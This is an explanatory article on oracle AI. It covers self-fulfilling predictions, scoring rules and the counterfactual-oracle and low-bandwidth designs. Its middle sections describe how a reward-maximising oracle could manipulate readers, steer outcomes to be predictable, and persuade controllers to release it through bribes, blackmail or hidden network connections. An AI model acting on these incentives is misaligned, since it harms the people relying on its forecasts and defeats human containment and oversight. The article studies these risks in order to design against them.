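# Manipulative answers from oracle AI and the counterfactual oracle

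## Question-answering AI and predictions that change what they predict

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system whose only intended output is answers to questions. It does not trade shares, send emails or operate machinery. A person asks it a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a definition in which an oracle takes no actions besides answering. Most proposals add confinement, or "boxing", which closes every route between the oracle and the outside world except a single output channel.

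The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to the encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum that discusses AI risk. The case for building an oracle starts from a worry about powerful AI in general. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) see no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and they expect a superintelligent system to have great power to direct the future according to goals that may be flawed. Getting the goals right had proved harder than expected, so they looked at limiting what the system can do. An oracle leaves all action to humans, who can refuse to act. The paper adds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

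Bostrom had made a more practical argument in December 2005, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*. He wrote that it might be easier to persuade people to ask an oracle a few wise questions first than to build a friendly AI that transforms the world, and that the answers could make the later steps safer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are now pursuing this idea in a research programme called "Scientist AI", which aims to build systems that predict and explain but have no goals of their own.

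How much safer this restriction makes an AI depends on the questions it is asked. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions a system that would report only whether a given theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build it safely, but it is unclear, according to the entry, how they could use it to save the world. Governments, firms and patients would most like to ask about the future, which depends partly on what people do after reading the answer. Even a perfect box would not remove this dependence because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, a boxed AI still affects the world through its answers.

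### Forecasts that people hear

Sociologists and economists faced the same problem with human forecasters. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes the Last National Bank, a fictional bank that is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and within two days the withdrawals have made the rumour true. Merton called a belief a "self-fulfilling prophecy" if it is false at first but provokes behaviour that makes it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

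The standard example of the second kind is a wheat forecast, which *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply and a sharp drop in price. The growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the oversupply never happens, and the price may even rise a little. The economist may have had a flawless model of the wheat market as it was before publication.

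The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that no one could forecast social events in public and be right. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) places him at the start of a long debate on the question. Karl Popper contributed the phrase "Oedipus effect", which the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among the later names for Merton's idea. The phrase refers to King Oedipus, whose parents brought a prophecy about by acting on it.

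*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes a prediction of which light will come on, then turns on the other one. A beginner could program such a box, yet even a forecaster with unlimited knowledge and computing power cannot give it a correct prediction, because the prediction helps to cause the result.

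### The reaction function and its fixed points

The reply to Morgenstern came from economics and requires some notation. A reader is any person or system that sees a forecast and may act on it. The reaction function f gives the expected outcome f(p) once readers have seen the forecaster announce p. The baseline is the expected outcome if nobody reads any answer. Heitzig writes it as f(∅), the reaction to an empty report, which is distinct from f(0), the reaction to an announcement of zero.

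Armstrong and O'Rourke supply a rule that makes these terms concrete. They imagine a company whose investors and customers read an oracle's profit forecast. Its profit then comes to 70 per cent of the baseline plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Suppose the baseline is 6. The reaction function is

f(p) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

If the oracle answers 6, which would have been exactly right had nobody read it, the encouraging forecast raises the company's profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An answer of 7.8 is also wrong, because it raises the profit to 8.88. The only answer that is still correct after publication is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

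An answer with this property is a self-fulfilling answer, or a fixed point of f, a value p for which f(p) = p. "Self-fulfilling" is broader here than in Merton's usage, which covers only prophecies that begin as false beliefs. Here it also covers a correct forecast of the comet's return, because the outcome is the same whatever anyone announces.

A self-defeating answer would have been correct if nobody had read it, but people's reactions to it make it wrong. Suppose a road will jam with probability 0.9 if no forecast goes out, but drivers who hear a forecast p stay at home in numbers that reduce the probability to f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 0.9 then reduces the probability of a jam to 0.18. Here too, one forecast remains correct after drivers react to it, since a forecast of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

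Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* that at least one correct public prediction exists if the predicted variable has a lower and an upper limit and the reaction function is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump. Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year.

For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph with the announced probability p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability f(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Announcement and result agree on the diagonal, where f(p) = p. The curve of f starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) cannot be above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The traffic curve, for instance, falls from 0.9 at p = 0 to 0.1 at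 p = 1 and crosses the diagonal at 0.5. Grunberg and Modigliani relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to forecasts of many variables at once.

The same fixed point has since appeared in economics as a rational-expectations equilibrium, a state in which the forecasts that people act on turn out right. In machine learning, it is the "performatively stable point" of a model whose predictions change the data it later receives.

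The theorem does not apply to Ismael's box because the box's curve has a break. Suppose the forecaster can announce a probability p of green, and the box flashes green whenever p is below one half and red otherwise. The curve runs along the top of the square as far as the middle, then drops to the bottom, and never touches the diagonal. If the box instead flashed green with probability 1 − p, it would still be less likely to flash green as p rose, but an announcement of 0.5 would be correct.

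Harel argues that breaks of this kind are common in social life. He repeats an objection from 1982 to Simon's election case. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so neither the share nor the reaction to a forecast of it can vary continuously. If a forecast of 50 per cent or less gave the candidate six votes and any higher forecast gave her four, for example, no announced share would come true. Pollsters also round their figures, and voters perceive 42.8752 per cent as 43. Demand may drop suddenly when a price rises from $39.99 to $40.

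These objections limit the theorem but don't overturn it. Continuity guarantees that a correct public prediction exists, but a discontinuous curve may still cross the diagonal, so Harel asks for a case-by-case examination. The ten-voter objection is also weaker when the forecast is of a probability or an average, because the expected vote share can take any value even if the actual share cannot. When there are many readers with different thresholds, their individual jumps combine into a nearly smooth curve, so discontinuity is a problem only where many thresholds coincide, as they may at $40. However, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

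Finding the correct prediction is harder than knowing that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that a forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the announcement. Each degree of belief gives a different curve and so a different correct prediction. Harel adds the problem of human inventiveness. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, given every technology that exists. The published warning then leads an engineer to invent a technology that prevents the impact. Nobody could have included that response in the reaction function beforehand. An AI that knew a great deal about its readers would presumably know more of the function than a human economist does, but Harel's point concerns reactions that no existing data would reveal.

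### More than one answer can come true

The curve in the square must cross the diagonal at least once, and it can cross many times. The number of crossings depends largely on whether people react against a forecast or along with it. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. Their curve slopes downwards and, if it is continuous, crosses the rising diagonal exactly once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Their curve slopes upwards and can cross the diagonal several times, because a forecast of calm keeps the money in the bank and a forecast of collapse empties it. Palacio-Vera finds that in a population made up wholly of trackers who believe what they hear, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

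In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and everyone's effort and money will depend on it. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that number the actual probability of success. Announcing 0.8 does too, but that outcome is unstable.

The stability of a fixed point depends on the slope of the curve where it crosses the diagonal. In the company's case, each extra unit of forecast profit adds only 0.6 to the actual profit. A forecaster who starts at the baseline of 6 and repeatedly replaces the forecast with the outcome it produces therefore gets 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, approaching 10.5. Where the curve is steeper than the diagonal, the same procedure moves the forecast away from the fixed point, and a small error in the announced forecast grows.

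This doesn't determine which fixed point a forecaster should announce. All three answers to the founder satisfy f(p) = p, so a reader who checks any of them against events will find it accurate. But announcing 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises her chance of success from 10% to 90%. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead of just one.

### Scoring a forecast

People also use accuracy after the event to reward forecasters, through a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome that followed into a number. The post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* calls a scoring rule proper if no report gives a forecaster a higher expected score than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one. Both definitions assume that the report does not affect the outcome.

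The usual example is the squared error. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow. If she announces p, her penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry, so her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². The table compares this with her expected penalty under a simpler rule, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

| Announced probability of rain | Expected squared error | Expected plain distance |
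|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the squared error, honesty costs least. Under the plain distance the forecaster does best to claim certainty, so that rule is not proper, however natural it looks. Algebra confirms the pattern for every belief. If she believes the probability is t and announces p, the expected squared error is

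t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)².

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and she cannot change it. The second measures the gap between what she announces and what she believes, and it is zero only when p = t.

Many other rules share this property. Armstrong and O'Rourke construct them for a forecast p of any quantity F by using a strictly convex, differentiable function g, whose graph always bends upwards. The forecaster receives a reward of g(p) + (F − p)g′(p), which is the height at F of the tangent to the graph at p. A strictly convex graph lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, so the expected reward is at most the value of g at the expected outcome, and equals it only when p is the expected outcome. Choosing g(p) = p² gives the squared error again, apart from a term F² that the forecaster cannot influence.

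These proofs assume that the forecast does not affect t. This is true of tomorrow's rain, but not of the company's profit or the traffic jam. For the jam, t = f(p), so changing the forecast changes both the gap between forecast and belief and the uncertainty term t(1 − t). The proof that an honest report earns the best score therefore no longer holds.

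## Why an oracle scored on outcomes has reason to manipulate its readers

When readers act on an oracle's answers, the oracle can raise its expected score either by forecasting the event better or by giving an answer that leads readers to change the event. If its makers reward accuracy after the event, it earns the same reward either way.

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the idea, which he said people kept reinventing, that an AI that only answered questions would need no goals, so nobody would have to get its goals right. He objected that answering questions well already requires a powerful selection process. The system has to decide what to find out, how to approach the problem and which of all possible responses to give. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and almost none of them answers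 any particular question. A machine that reliably outputs a good answer is choosing by some standard, whether or not anyone calls it a goal. Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because answering a question doesn't feel like wanting something. For example, a man who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 doesn't notice himself pursuing a goal, even though he had to buy a watch and, as an infant, learn to turn his head.

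This argument shows that an oracle selects its answers, but not what standard it uses to select them. Consider two programs that forecast whether a bank will fail. One estimates the probability from the bank's accounts and prints it. The other predicts how depositors would react to each number it could print, then prints the one with the best expected score. Both programs only answer questions, and both would give the same forecast of tomorrow's rain, but only the second has a reason to frighten or reassure depositors.

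In a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it considers the effects of its answer when choosing the answer, and "consequence-blind" if it does not. The argument against scoring oracles on outcomes is about consequence-aware oracles.

### Why a sealed box does not help

Even a perfect box would not stop depositors from reacting to the oracle's answers. The oracle's engineers built it to inform people's decisions, so they cannot block this influence without losing the oracle's benefit.

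Programmers also cannot simply give the oracle a goal of having no effects besides its answers. Yudkowsky considers an AI that would suffer an infinite penalty if it affected the world in any other way. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the computer, and chaotic processes can magnify small disturbances into large ones. Every option therefore incurs the infinite penalty, so the goal gives the AI no basis for choosing between them. Even a workable version of the rule would exempt the answers, which are how the oracle influences its readers. Yudkowsky argues that specifying "do nothing except answer questions, in the way the programmers meant" is itself a hard problem in AI alignment, though he does not conclude that building an oracle is impossible.

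*Thinking inside the box* examined methods of controlling an oracle and similarly concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An oracle can gain from influencing its readers in three ways, even if its containment has no flaws. Its answers can cause the outcomes they predict, make events easier to predict, or persuade readers to release the oracle or give it control of its reward.

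### Answers that make themselves true

Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Rubi and Johannes found the same pattern in two online prediction markets, where users bet on whether a particular person would find a romantic partner or a research partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable, and a low one may lead people to suspect a hidden flaw, so either can affect whether anyone gets in touch.

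People would like the oracle to choose whichever of these forecasts is best for humanity, but then its makers would have to teach it what is good for humanity. Rubi and Johannes point out that people turned to oracles to avoid that problem.

An oracle that maximises its expected score will choose the self-fulfilling answer that makes the outcome most certain. In Heitzig's example of a start-up founder, the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling. A self-fulfilling forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. The oracle would therefore avoid 0.8 and be indifferent between the other two, although the founder would much prefer a 90% chance to a 10% chance.

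Such an oracle's record of accuracy would probably lead readers to rely on it more, which would strengthen their reactions to its next forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for an oracle whose answers people read are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, so that its answer largely determines what happens.

### Answers that make events easier to predict

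An answer can also earn a good score without coming true. The oracle gains by giving a false answer if that answer lowers the uncertainty term of the expected squared error by more than it raises the term for the gap between forecast and true probability. Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scoring rules in general give higher expected scores when the outcome probabilities are more extreme.

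As an illustration, suppose an oracle announces the probability p that a bank will fail this year. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw more money when it is gloomier, so the true probability becomes f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Writing t for this true probability, the expected squared error is

t(1 − t) + (p − t)² = 0.20 + 0.20p − 0.20p².

| Announced probability of failure | True probability after the announcement | Cost of uncertainty, t(1 − t) | Cost of the gap, (p − t)² | Expected squared error |
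|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0100 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.0100 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |

The only self-fulfilling answer is a 0.5 probability of failure, and it has the worst expected score. The oracle does best by announcing that the bank is certain to survive or certain to fail. Both announcements are false, since they make the true probability of failure 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The gap between the announced and true probabilities adds 0.04 to the oracle's expected penalty, but moving the bank away from even odds removes 0.09.

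Because the two extreme announcements score equally well, the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail. If the bank is slightly weaker, so that announcing p makes the true probability of failure 0.25 + 0.6p, the oracle scores best by announcing 1, that failure is certain. Its expected penalty is then 0.15, compared with 0.25 for announcing 0. Announcing 1 raises the true probability of failure to 0.85, whereas announcing 0 would have kept it at 0.25.

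The size of the distortion depends on how strongly depositors react. If the true probability were 0.2 + 0.3p, the self-fulfilling answer would be about 0.29 and the score-maximising answer would be 0.125. The oracle would no longer gain by claiming certainty. It would still understate the danger, because the true probability after it announces 0.125 is about 0.24.

Readers could eventually notice this kind of distortion by comparing forecasts with outcomes. In the original example, if the oracle gave a forecast of 0 for many similar banks, about one in five would fail. The same comparison would not expose an oracle that gives only self-fulfilling answers and picks the ones that raise its score.

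Hudson gives a medical example in which no correct public forecast exists. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the oracle predicts 90%, the patient gets the care and the risk falls to 20%. If it predicts 20%, the patient does not get the care and the risk stays at 90%.

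The forecast with the best expected score is 70%, the highest figure that does not lead to extra care. The true risk is then 90%, and the expected squared error is 0.13, of which 0.09 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and 0.04 from the gap between the forecast and the true risk. Any higher forecast leads to extra care, which reduces the risk to 20%, but its expected squared error is above 0.41. The oracle therefore scores best with the forecast that leaves these patients without the care that would save most of them.

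Hudson adds that under gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting it in small steps to reduce its error, the forecasts would fluctuate around the 70% threshold rather than settle on this answer. The example is therefore a warning about systems that find the best-scoring answer, by whatever means, and does not imply that every hospital forecasting program will behave this way.

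Some authors extend the argument to extreme cases. Hudson observes that a dead human is more predictable than a living one, and Rubi and Johannes suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. An oracle can indeed improve its score by making people's lives more predictable, but whether any answer could have effects on that scale would depend on how capable the oracle was and how far people trusted it.

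### Answers that win release or control of the reward

Readers can affect an oracle's reward without changing the event it forecasts. They may record the scores, maintain the computer or decide what to ask next. Armstrong and O'Rourke, drawing on the 2012 paper, list several ways a capable oracle might get its controllers to give it more power. It could pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, threaten blackmail or manipulate people socially. It could also give answers whose effects on the world later lead to its release. For instance, an engineer might ask for the design of a better oracle, receive one with a hidden network connection, and build it.

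Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the problem to a single decision. A person asks a question, and the oracle chooses one output from a list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, end the episode, which is the period over which the oracle receives its reward. The output e leads to the oracle's release and earns the maximum possible reward. Because every other reward is strictly lower, an oracle that maximises reward chooses e, whether or not e is true or even answers the question.

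The model makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, so it can find e.
- At least one available output would eventually lead to its release.
- Release earns more than any honest answer could.
- The oracle chooses whatever output maximises its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke defend this approach on the grounds that nobody knows how powerful AI will become, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions users will take. A design that is safe under the worst assumptions should also be safe under milder ones. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the model is useful for testing designs but not for estimating how likely an escape is.

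The incentive to manipulate changes if the oracle is unsure whether it will succeed. Suppose rewards normally run from 0 to 1 and an honest answer gets 0.79 on average. A manipulative answer gets 1 if it leads to the oracle's release and 0.5 if it fails. Manipulation then has the higher expected reward only if its probability of success is above 58%. But if a released oracle could give itself a reward of 100, a probability of about 0.3% would be enough. The incentive therefore depends at least as much on what the oracle would gain from release as on how persuasive it is.

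An oracle in a perfect box might still persuade the people outside, who are part of the system. Yudkowsky wrote that human beings "are not secure systems." Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which people playing an oracle succeeded surprisingly often in persuading someone playing its supervisor to let it out. This suggests that one human can sometimes talk another into opening the box, though informal role-play gives little idea of how often a trained operator would open it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe news aggregation programs as very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver stories that reinforce their users' existing views.

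An oracle could gain control of its reward without escaping. If it were rewarded for each question it answered, for example, it would earn more in a world full of easy questions. Yudkowsky imagines an absurd extreme, a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick answers. More ordinarily, an oracle that maximizes its total reward might steer its users away from hard subjects.

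An episodic oracle cares only about its reward for the present question, so it has no reason to influence later ones. But in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, it would still choose e if release increased its reward within the same episode.

### Whether a predictor needs to want anything

People disagree about whether a system that only predicts would manipulate its readers. The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this disagreement in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a general-purpose prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story remarks that the machine's answer is not really separate from the observation it expects. If this means that the machine never compares the effects of different answers, then it is like the program that estimates a bank's chance of failure from its accounts, and it does not look for an answer that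 would change what the depositors do.

This is a good objection to the claim that every predictor will manipulate people, but it does not show that a predictor would need desires to do so. A chess program sacrifices a knight when its search finds that this leads to a better position, and we can explain the move without deciding whether the program wants to win. Similarly, an oracle that searches through possible answers and compares their expected scores will give the one with the highest, even if that answer works by alarming depositors.

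The oracle does not have to perform this search itself. Hudson identifies four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence, even if nobody deliberately trains it on the effects of its forecasts:

- It may search for the answer with the best expected score, either because its makers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Its makers or the market may keep the predictors that score best and discard the rest.
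- It may learn only from historical data and then work in a setting where its answers affect events.
- Its makers may develop it by some method other than gradient descent.

Selection among predictors can produce manipulation without any planning. Suppose the intensive care unit tries ten forecasting programs for a year and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. One of them happens to predict exactly 70% for the patients in Hudson's example. On those patients it will tend to score better than a program that predicts 90%, because more of its patients will die, which is the outcome it forecast as likely. The hospital may then keep the more harmful program, although the staff never considered the forecast's effect on the patients and the program never computed that effect.

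Rubi and Johannes observe that historical data contains no cases in which the new oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. A consequence-blind oracle and a consequence-aware one can therefore fit the data equally well and then behave differently once people start reading their answers. The makers cannot tell from a good score on past data which of the two they have, and researchers disagree about which one training is likely to produce.

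A predictor might make self-fulfilling prophecies even without a detailed model of itself. The post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a version of the Predict-O-Matic that models most of the world roughly and examines a part of it closely only when doing so would improve its prediction. This machine might model itself only from the outside, as one more object in the world. The post suggests that a belief in "superpredictors" could then lead it to self-fulfilling prophecies. If the machine believed that a certain forecaster was always right, it would expect that forecaster's announcements to come true, and the forecaster might be the machine itself. This is a conjecture about one imagined design, but it means that removing an oracle's knowledge of its own workings might not prevent the problem.

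The argument that an oracle has reason to manipulate its readers therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that what readers do after seeing an answer affects the oracle's reward. The second is that some process, either a search within the oracle or selection during its development, favours answers because they increase the reward, including through their effects on readers. The argument that an oracle will seek release also assumes that release would increase its reward and that some answer it can give would lead to its release.

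None of these assumptions requires consciousness, malice or a desire for freedom, and any of them can be false. If people ask only whether a conjecture has a proof, their reactions cannot change the correct answer, so the oracle can gain by manipulating them only if they can alter the reward itself. A program has no reason to manipulate anyone if it never compares the effects of its answers and nobody selected it for those effects, even when its forecasts change market prices.

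## The counterfactual oracle, scored only on answers nobody reads

An oracle that cares only about its reward has no reason to manipulate its readers if nothing they do can change that reward. The counterfactual oracle is an attempt to meet this condition. Its makers hide a small, random share of its answers from everyone and reward it only for those. People read all its other answers, which earn no reward.

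Armstrong (2017) proposed this design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The paper also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that its users believe to be safe.

### One question from start to finish

An erasure event is a random event in which nobody sees the oracle's answer and a machine scores it automatically. Armstrong gives this event a low probability. Suppose it is 1 in 20, and the manager of a company wants to know next year's profit. A single episode then has these steps:

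1. The manager defines the quantity F that she wants to know, here the profit in the company's audited accounts at the end of the year.
2. The oracle produces a number o, and the computer stores it inside the box.
3. A random device determines whether the erasure event E occurs.
4. If E occurs, nobody sees o, and the company spends the year without a forecast. An automatic system then looks up the profit, compares it with o and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
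5. If E does not occur, the oracle immediately receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then does the manager read o.

The word "erasure" is slightly misleading, because the computer has to keep the answer in order to score it.

In the previous section's model, the output e leads to the oracle's release and earns it the maximum reward. The order of events in the last step removes that reward. If the manager reads e, the oracle has already received its final reward of 0, and being released cannot raise it. If an erasure occurs, nobody reads e, so it cannot lead to release. The oracle therefore gains nothing from e beyond its value as a forecast.

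A counterfactual oracle can answer several questions in one episode, with the separate scores added to give its reward. It can also give probabilities, because if F is 1 when a bank fails and 0 when it survives, the expected value of F is the probability of failure. Armstrong also allows questions such as "which outcome is most likely, and how likely is it?" He scores these with a rule under which the expected score for an honest answer rises with the probability of the named outcome, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely one. He does not limit the length of answers, because when people read an answer, a long and persuasive one gets no more reward than a short one.

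### Why the best answer is the baseline

Write 𝔼 for an expected value, to keep it distinct from the erasure event E. Let I_E be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it does not, and let S(F, o) be the score that a proper scoring rule gives to the answer o. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Because this is 0 whenever people read the answer, only the erased episodes contribute to the expected reward:

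𝔼(R) = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle cannot change P(E), so its best answer is the one with the highest expected score in the erased episodes. In those episodes nobody has seen the answer, so the answer cannot affect the outcome:

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast does not affect the event, and this equation restores that condition. The oracle therefore scores highest by answering o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected outcome if nobody reads its answer. This is the baseline, f(∅).

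With the squared error, the expected penalty is

P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²].

The variance term measures how unpredictable the profit is when nobody has read a forecast. An oracle scored after people read its answers could reduce the corresponding term by pushing events towards a more predictable outcome. For the counterfactual oracle, the variance term does not depend on o, so only the second term affects which answer the oracle chooses.

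In the bank example from the previous section, the probability of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.6p if depositors read a forecast p, and an oracle scored on the outcome does best by announcing 0 or 1. Suppose also that the bank has a 30% chance of failing if depositors hear nothing, and that erasures occur 1 time in 20.

| Announced probability of failure | Expected squared error, scored after depositors read it | Expected penalty for a counterfactual oracle |
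|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.0150 |
| 0.3 | 0.2420 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.0350 |

The counterfactual oracle announces a 0.3 probability that the bank will fail. In 19 cases out of 20 the depositors read this number, and the probability rises to 0.38. The answer still influences the bank, and it is wrong when they read it. The design removes only the oracle's reason to choose an answer for its influence. It doesn't settle whether people can make good use of a forecast that assumes nobody reads it.

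### What the proof requires

The oracle must be unable to predict whether an erasure will occur. If it could predict that people would read its answer, every possible answer would score 0, and it would have no reason to prefer an honest answer to a manipulative one.

The oracle's answer must not affect the random draw that decides whether it is erased. A squared-error penalty is at best 0, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would prevent them all to avoid being penalized. The draw should also be unrelated to the event being predicted. For example, if answers were erased only when a power cut wiped the screen, the oracle would forecast the company's profit in years with power cuts.

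The equation 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) also fails if an erased answer leaks. For instance, an engineer might look at the stored number and mention it to an investor. A less obvious leak occurs if the manager asks the same question again right after an erasure and reads the second answer. The profit in the erased episode would then depend on a forecast that people had read. Armstrong considers it crucial that the manager wait until the first question has resolved, because her behaviour after erasures determines what the oracle predicts in every other episode. Other AI systems that remain active after an erasure can cause a similar problem.

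The scoring system must also be secure, because an oracle that could alter its recorded score could score well without forecasting anything. The manager must define F so precisely that a machine can measure it without her help. Armstrong mentions that users could enter part of the result themselves, but they would need great discipline to do so dispassionately after an erasure.

Finally, the oracle must be episodic. *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, explains that such an oracle runs for a single episode, receives its reward by the end of it, gets no further questions before then and aims only to do well in that episode. Without this restriction, the oracle could benefit from an answer that is read, even though that answer earns a reward of 0. For example, the answer could persuade the manager to ask easier questions next year, which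 would improve the oracle's scores in later erasures.

The proof holds for any erasure probability above zero, but high and low probabilities each have practical drawbacks. At 1 in 20, the manager gets no answer to 5% of her questions. At 1 in 1,000, she would rarely miss an answer, but an oracle that learned only from erased episodes would need an average of a thousand questions for each new piece of training data.

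### A test with 26 companies

Armstrong tried the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode, the network predicted the profit of one of 26 fictional companies, chosen at random. If the prediction was erased, the company earned its baseline profit. Otherwise it earned 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction, as in the first section. The network learned only from episodes in which the prediction was erased.

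Armstrong drew each baseline from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average baseline ranged from 23 for the first company to −2 for the last. Training reduced the network's error on erased episodes, but its error on read episodes never fell below a certain level.

Once the network correctly predicts a company's baseline b, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b under the rule if people read the prediction, so the prediction is too low by 0.3b. In a simplified case without noise, with baselines from 25 down to 0, the error on erased episodes would go to zero. The average of b² over the 26 companies would be 212.5, so the mean squared error on read episodes would be 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.

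With the noise and averages Armstrong used, a network that had learned every average baseline exactly would still have a mean squared error of 1 on erased episodes and about 15.5 on read ones.

Early in training, the network's error was smaller on the read episodes than on the erased ones. Armstrong attributes this to the self-confirming part of the rule, which pulls the profit towards whatever the network predicts. The arithmetic supports this, since a network that predicts 0 for everything is off by b after an erasure but by only 0.7b when people read the prediction.

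A developer who judged this network by its results in use would therefore conclude that it forecasts poorly, although it had learned exactly what it was designed to learn. The experiment confirms that a simple network trained on erased episodes converges to the baseline. It provides little evidence about how a more capable oracle would behave, because this network could not have planned to manipulate anyone, and its "readers" were a fixed formula.

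### Limiting the answers instead

A low-bandwidth oracle, by contrast, receives a reward that depends on what happens after people read its answers. The protection comes from limiting what it can say.

Armstrong explains the limit by analogy with cryptography. Alice asks the questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. The oracle earns the maximum reward if it can pass Eve a secret key K. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to let the oracle out of its box. Longer arguments have a better chance of persuading her, just as longer messages can carry longer keys.

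If the oracle has to choose its answer from a list L, the answer conveys only which item it chose. An answer chosen from a list of 32 can carry up to 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32. The list must therefore be much shorter than 2 to the power |K|, where |K| is the length of the key in bits.

But nobody knows how long a message the oracle would need to escape. Armstrong suggests that a very short message might be enough if the box had a flaw the oracle could exploit. The oracle might need an enormous message to persuade a large group of sceptics, each with a veto. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm an answer can do. Naming one bank out of 32 as the next to fail takes only 5 bits, but could start a run on it. Alice therefore has to consider the effects of every answer on the list as well as the list's length.

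Alice defines her question mainly through the reward. If she wants to know which of ten stocks will perform best this year, she can reward the oracle according to the final rank r of the stock it names. Armstrong gives two formulas:

- (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), which gives 1 for the best stock, about 0.89 for the second and 0 for the worst.
- 1/r, which gives 1 for the best stock but only 0.5 for the second.

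The second formula gives the oracle a stronger reason to look for the winner instead of a safe choice near the top.

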